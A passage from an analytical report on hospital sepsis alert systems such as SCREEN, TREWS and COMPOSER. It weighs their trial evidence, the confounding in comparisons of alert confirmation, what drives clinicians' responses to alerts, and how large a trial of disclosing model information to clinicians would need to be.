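| Deaths in hospital | 8.0% | 4.6% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in deaths was not. With so few patients, the result is compatible with anything from a fall in the death rate of about seven percentage points to a slight rise. Antibiotic use was about the same in both groups, which suggests that the flag led to earlier treatment without adding much unnecessary treatment.

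The trial took place at one hospital, and the same staff treated both groups, so anything they learned from flagged patients could have benefited the others. The flag's effect also can't be separated from the pharmacist's. Once a doctor had ordered antibiotics, patients in the flagged group received them in a median of 0.4 hours, compared with 0.7 hours in the other group. Most of that gain probably came from the pharmacist, and disclosing facts about the model would not have produced it.

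Tarabichi said that the team "fought the urge to show numbers" and chose an all-or-none alert, partly because clinicians struggle with concepts like sensitivity and calibration. The trial shows that an alert can speed up treatment even when the screen gives almost no information about the model. It doesn't show whether stating the alert's accuracy on the screen would have made clinicians' response better or worse.

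### The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia

The largest trial, SCREEN, tested an alert based on a fixed rule rather than a predictive model. The rule, qSOFA, gives one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness. The alert fired when a patient scored two points within 12 hours. Under HTI-1, the alert would have counted as an evidence-based tool.

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial's stepped-wedge design. At first, the alert ran silently in all 45 wards. Every two months, five more wards, in random order, began showing it to staff, until all did. Nurses had to tell the medical team about an alert and record that a doctor had received the message. Doctors had to record whether they thought the patient had sepsis.

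Staff attended training before their ward switched over. Managers received reports every two weeks on how many alerts staff had answered and how quickly, but not on how often the alerts were right.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reported that the alert reduced deaths, but the reduction appears only in the adjusted figures. According to Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial, which has the same title, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards with visible alerts and 3.1% on wards with silent ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%).

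The adjustment matters because wards with visible alerts contributed more patients from the later months, during the COVID-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of their patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% on wards with silent alerts, and more of them had weakened immune systems. The adjusted result implies that about 3.7% of patients on the visible-alert wards would have died without the alert. That is plausible, but it depends on how well the statistical model captured changes in patients and treatment during the pandemic. Sensible Medicine, a medical commentary site, criticised the paper for stressing the relative reduction and for not mentioning in its conclusion that the researchers counted only deaths in hospital.

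Other results were mixed. Patients on wards with visible alerts needed drugs to support their blood pressure less often. But their odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can cause, were 30% higher, and their odds of starting kidney replacement therapy were 20% higher. Some staff may have responded to alerts with unnecessary treatment.

On wards with visible alerts, doctors in the trial acknowledged alerts for 72% of flagged patients. Within 12 hours, 14% of the flagged patients had a lactate test and 14% received intravenous fluids, compared with 10% and 7% when the alert was silent. Even if no patient had both, most acknowledged alerts were followed by neither within that time, so an acknowledgement doesn't show that a doctor acted on the alert. Many of those patients may not have needed either, since qSOFA also flags people who don't have sepsis.

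### Smaller tests of sepsis alerts

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, reports results for 574 patients with sepsis from a cluster-randomised trial at a Thai hospital. The trial assigned groups instead of individual patients to either a machine learning alert or conventional care. With the alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it, but the median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50. The hospital already gave antibiotics quickly, so the alert could not shorten the wait by much.

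In *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool*, Suttapanit, Dangprasert and colleagues (2022) compared two periods at a Bangkok emergency department and found that patients did not get antibiotics earlier with a new warning score than with the criteria it replaced.

### Before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examines COMPOSER's launch at two University of California San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

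The death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The researchers reported a reduction of 1.9 points because their statistical model predicted that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on that prediction, and the observed rate was only just below the predicted range of 9.8% to 13.0%. Both departments introduced the alert at the same time, which left no comparison group, and deaths fell significantly at only one of them.

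An alert can also make survival look better by adding milder cases to the sepsis count. If it leads staff to order cultures and antibiotics for people with mild illness, some of them will meet the definition of sepsis. The departments recorded about 7.2 cases a day before the launch and 7.9 after. Winter infections could explain that rise, and measures of organ failure at the start of sepsis were about the same in both periods, so any such effect was probably small.

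Nurses saw the main reasons for each score, which is more than staff saw in Cleveland or Saudi Arabia. Because every nurse saw these reasons, nobody can tell whether showing them made a difference.

COMPOSER's designers also dealt with one kind of limitation without telling clinicians about it. When a patient's data differ too much from the training data, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and raises no alert. In earlier tests this reduced false alarms by 75%.

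### Why early confirmation can mislead

The TREWS researchers reported that patients with sepsis died less often when clinicians confirmed their alerts within three hours than when they did not. Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups; clinicians' decisions determined which group each patient was in. The difference therefore does not show that overriding an alert causes deaths or that reducing overrides would prevent them.

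Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients with sepsis but has no effect on anyone. Doctors already suspect sepsis in 600 of them, and 10% of those patients die. Doctors don't suspect it in the other 400, who are treated later, and 20% of them die. Doctors confirm 80% of the alerts that match their suspicions and 40% of the others.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors confirmed the alert early | 640 | 80 | 12.5% |
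| Doctors did not | 360 | 60 | 16.7% |

The death rate is four points lower in the early group, although the alert did nothing.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated a similar effect with real records in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*. They assigned each patient an imaginary alert at a random time after arrival in the emergency department. They put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above a low cut-off into an "early response" group and everyone else into a comparison group. In data from San Diego, 3.3% of the early response group died, compared with 6.4% of the comparison group. In data from an Atlanta hospital, the figures were 3.6% and 5.1%. Both gaps disappeared once the team adjusted for whether a lactate result was available.

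In their reply, *Addressing the 'coin flip model'*, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) argued that real doctors would not respond to random alerts in this way. They also checked how often clinicians had begun investigating or treating sepsis before the TREWS alert.

| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within three hours (4,220 patients) | Not confirmed by then (2,657 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 74% | 65% |
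| Blood culture | 70% | 51% |
| Intravenous fluids | 56% | 48% |

After further adjustment for these orders, the time of day and how busy the unit was, the death rate was still 2.7 points lower in the early group (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5).

The critics were right that clinicians often suspected sepsis before they confirmed an alert, but their simulation exaggerated the link between suspicion and confirmation. The adjusted result makes some benefit from early confirmation more likely. It can't establish that benefit, because a doctor may suspect sepsis before ordering anything, and researchers can't adjust for unrecorded suspicions. Both teams also had a commercial interest. Nemati and Shashikumar, who also worked on COMPOSER, co-founded a company, and Saria has a post at a health AI company.

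Boussina and colleagues' data on nurses' responses have the same weakness. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately, but nurses probably chose that option more often for patients who were obviously ill.

### What went with a response to alerts

In these studies, staff's response varied with who received the alert, how many alerts they got and how well they knew the tool.

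In San Diego, the team sent alerts to nurses because they open patients' charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once. Nurses left only 5.9% of the alerts unanswered and said they would notify a doctor immediately in about 55% of cases. In earlier tests, only about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct at the threshold it used. If that held after the launch, most of these notifications concerned patients without sepsis. Passing on an alert takes little effort, so nurses' low override rate may only mean that they leave doctors to judge which alerts are correct.

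In Cleveland, the flag appeared on a board that staff already used, so they didn't need to open another screen. The message to a pharmacist also gave one person a specific job. Tarabichi considered the pharmacists well placed to lead the response.

The number of alerts mattered too. The San Diego nurses received fewer than two alerts a month each. At the TREWS hospitals, if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, clinicians were less likely to evaluate a new one promptly. The developers had responded to clinicians' feedback by delaying alerts until there was a sign of organ dysfunction, which makes alerts more credible but gives less warning.

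Experience with the tool was one of the factors most strongly associated with a prompt response to alerts. Among TREWS patients with sepsis, clinicians who had recently used the tool were 22% more likely than other clinicians to evaluate an alert within three hours, and emergency department staff were 22% more likely to do so than other staff. These associations may not be causal, since clinicians who liked the tool from the start may also have used it more. Before launch at each hospital, the TREWS team met clinicians to explain the tool, ran it silently and tried it with a small group. The San Diego and Saudi teams also trained staff, so none of the studies measured what an alert would achieve without training.

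*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that working with clinicians on the design from the start was a major reason TREWS did better than Epic's model. This may be true, but the evidence that TREWS reduced deaths comes from the disputed comparison of early and late confirmation. The Epic model also did well in Cleveland, where the committee involved staff in planning how to use it.

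At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct sepsis alert in the evening or at night, and when the patient was younger or lacked typical symptoms. The dismissals for patients without typical symptoms are the most worrying, because an alert is most useful when sepsis is not obvious.

Few of these influences correspond to any of the 31 source attributes. A clinician who had read them all would still have been busy at night and might still have received too many alerts. Information about the model could plausibly help with patients who lack typical symptoms. If local testing showed that the model often identified these patients correctly, the alert could include that finding. None of the four studies tested this.

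### How large a trial would need to be

If a trial randomly gave some clinicians information about the model, the usual formula for the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the information and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Together they contribute a factor of about 7.85.

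Suppose that clinicians override 85% of alerts and that disclosure lowers this to 80%. A study would need about 900 alerts in each group to detect that difference with 80% power at a two-sided 5% significance level.

That number assumes responses to alerts are independent, but one clinician's responses tend to be alike. If each clinician sees 20 alerts and their responses have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 2,600 alerts from 131 clinicians in each group. At the San Diego nurses' rate of 1.65 alerts a month, each nurse would take about a year to see 20, which a large health system could manage.

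However, overrides could fall simply because clinicians accepted more false alarms. When about one alert in six is correct, a trial would need about 5,200 alerts in each group to detect the same five-point fall in overrides among patients who have sepsis, even without the allowance for similar responses.

A trial that measured deaths would have to be far larger than one that measured overrides. To detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 9.5%, it would need about 55,000 patients in each group, because the difference is a tenth of the one for overrides and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. In the 2021 validation study at Michigan, the original Epic model flagged 843 patients with sepsis. If the trial enrolled only such patients, it would need about 130 hospitals like Michigan's to take part for as long as that study lasted.

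Even that fall is optimistic if disclosure makes clinicians accept more alerts of every kind. If the override rate fell by five percentage points, five more of every 100 flagged patients with sepsis would get a response. At a death rate of 10%, about one in ten of these additional patients would otherwise die, so the response would have to prevent all of those deaths to lower the overall rate by half a point, to 9.5%. If it prevented half of them, the rate would fall to 9.75%.

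| Effect of disclosure | Death rate | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Five points fewer overrides for all patients, and a response prevents every death | 10% to 9.5% | About 55,000 |
| The same, but a response prevents half of the deaths | 10% to 9.75% | About 224,000 |
| All the extra responses go to patients with sepsis, and prevent half of the deaths | 10% to 8.6% | About 6,400 |

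The last row uses the invented hospital's proportions, in which 40 of 230 alerts are correct. If clinicians responded to 50 more of every 1,000 alerts and all 50 concerned patients with sepsis, they would reach an additional 29% of the flagged patients with sepsis. No real disclosure would work this well, but the table shows that the size of the trial depends mostly on whether the information helps clinicians tell true alarms from false ones. The patients whom clinicians overlook may be at higher or lower risk than average, which would change all three figures.

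Assigning whole wards instead of individual clinicians would keep colleagues from passing on the information, but would need more patients. In SCREEN, for example, researchers planned to detect a fall in deaths from 3.13% to 2.46%, according to Critical Care Reviews. The formula gives about 9,500 patients per group, or 19,000 in total, but the team needed 65,250. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* explains that they randomised wards, where patients share staff and routines, and switched them over in stages.

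Under HTI-1, each hospital chose which users could open the source attributes, so a hospital could already have run a trial by choosing those users at random and measuring overrides.
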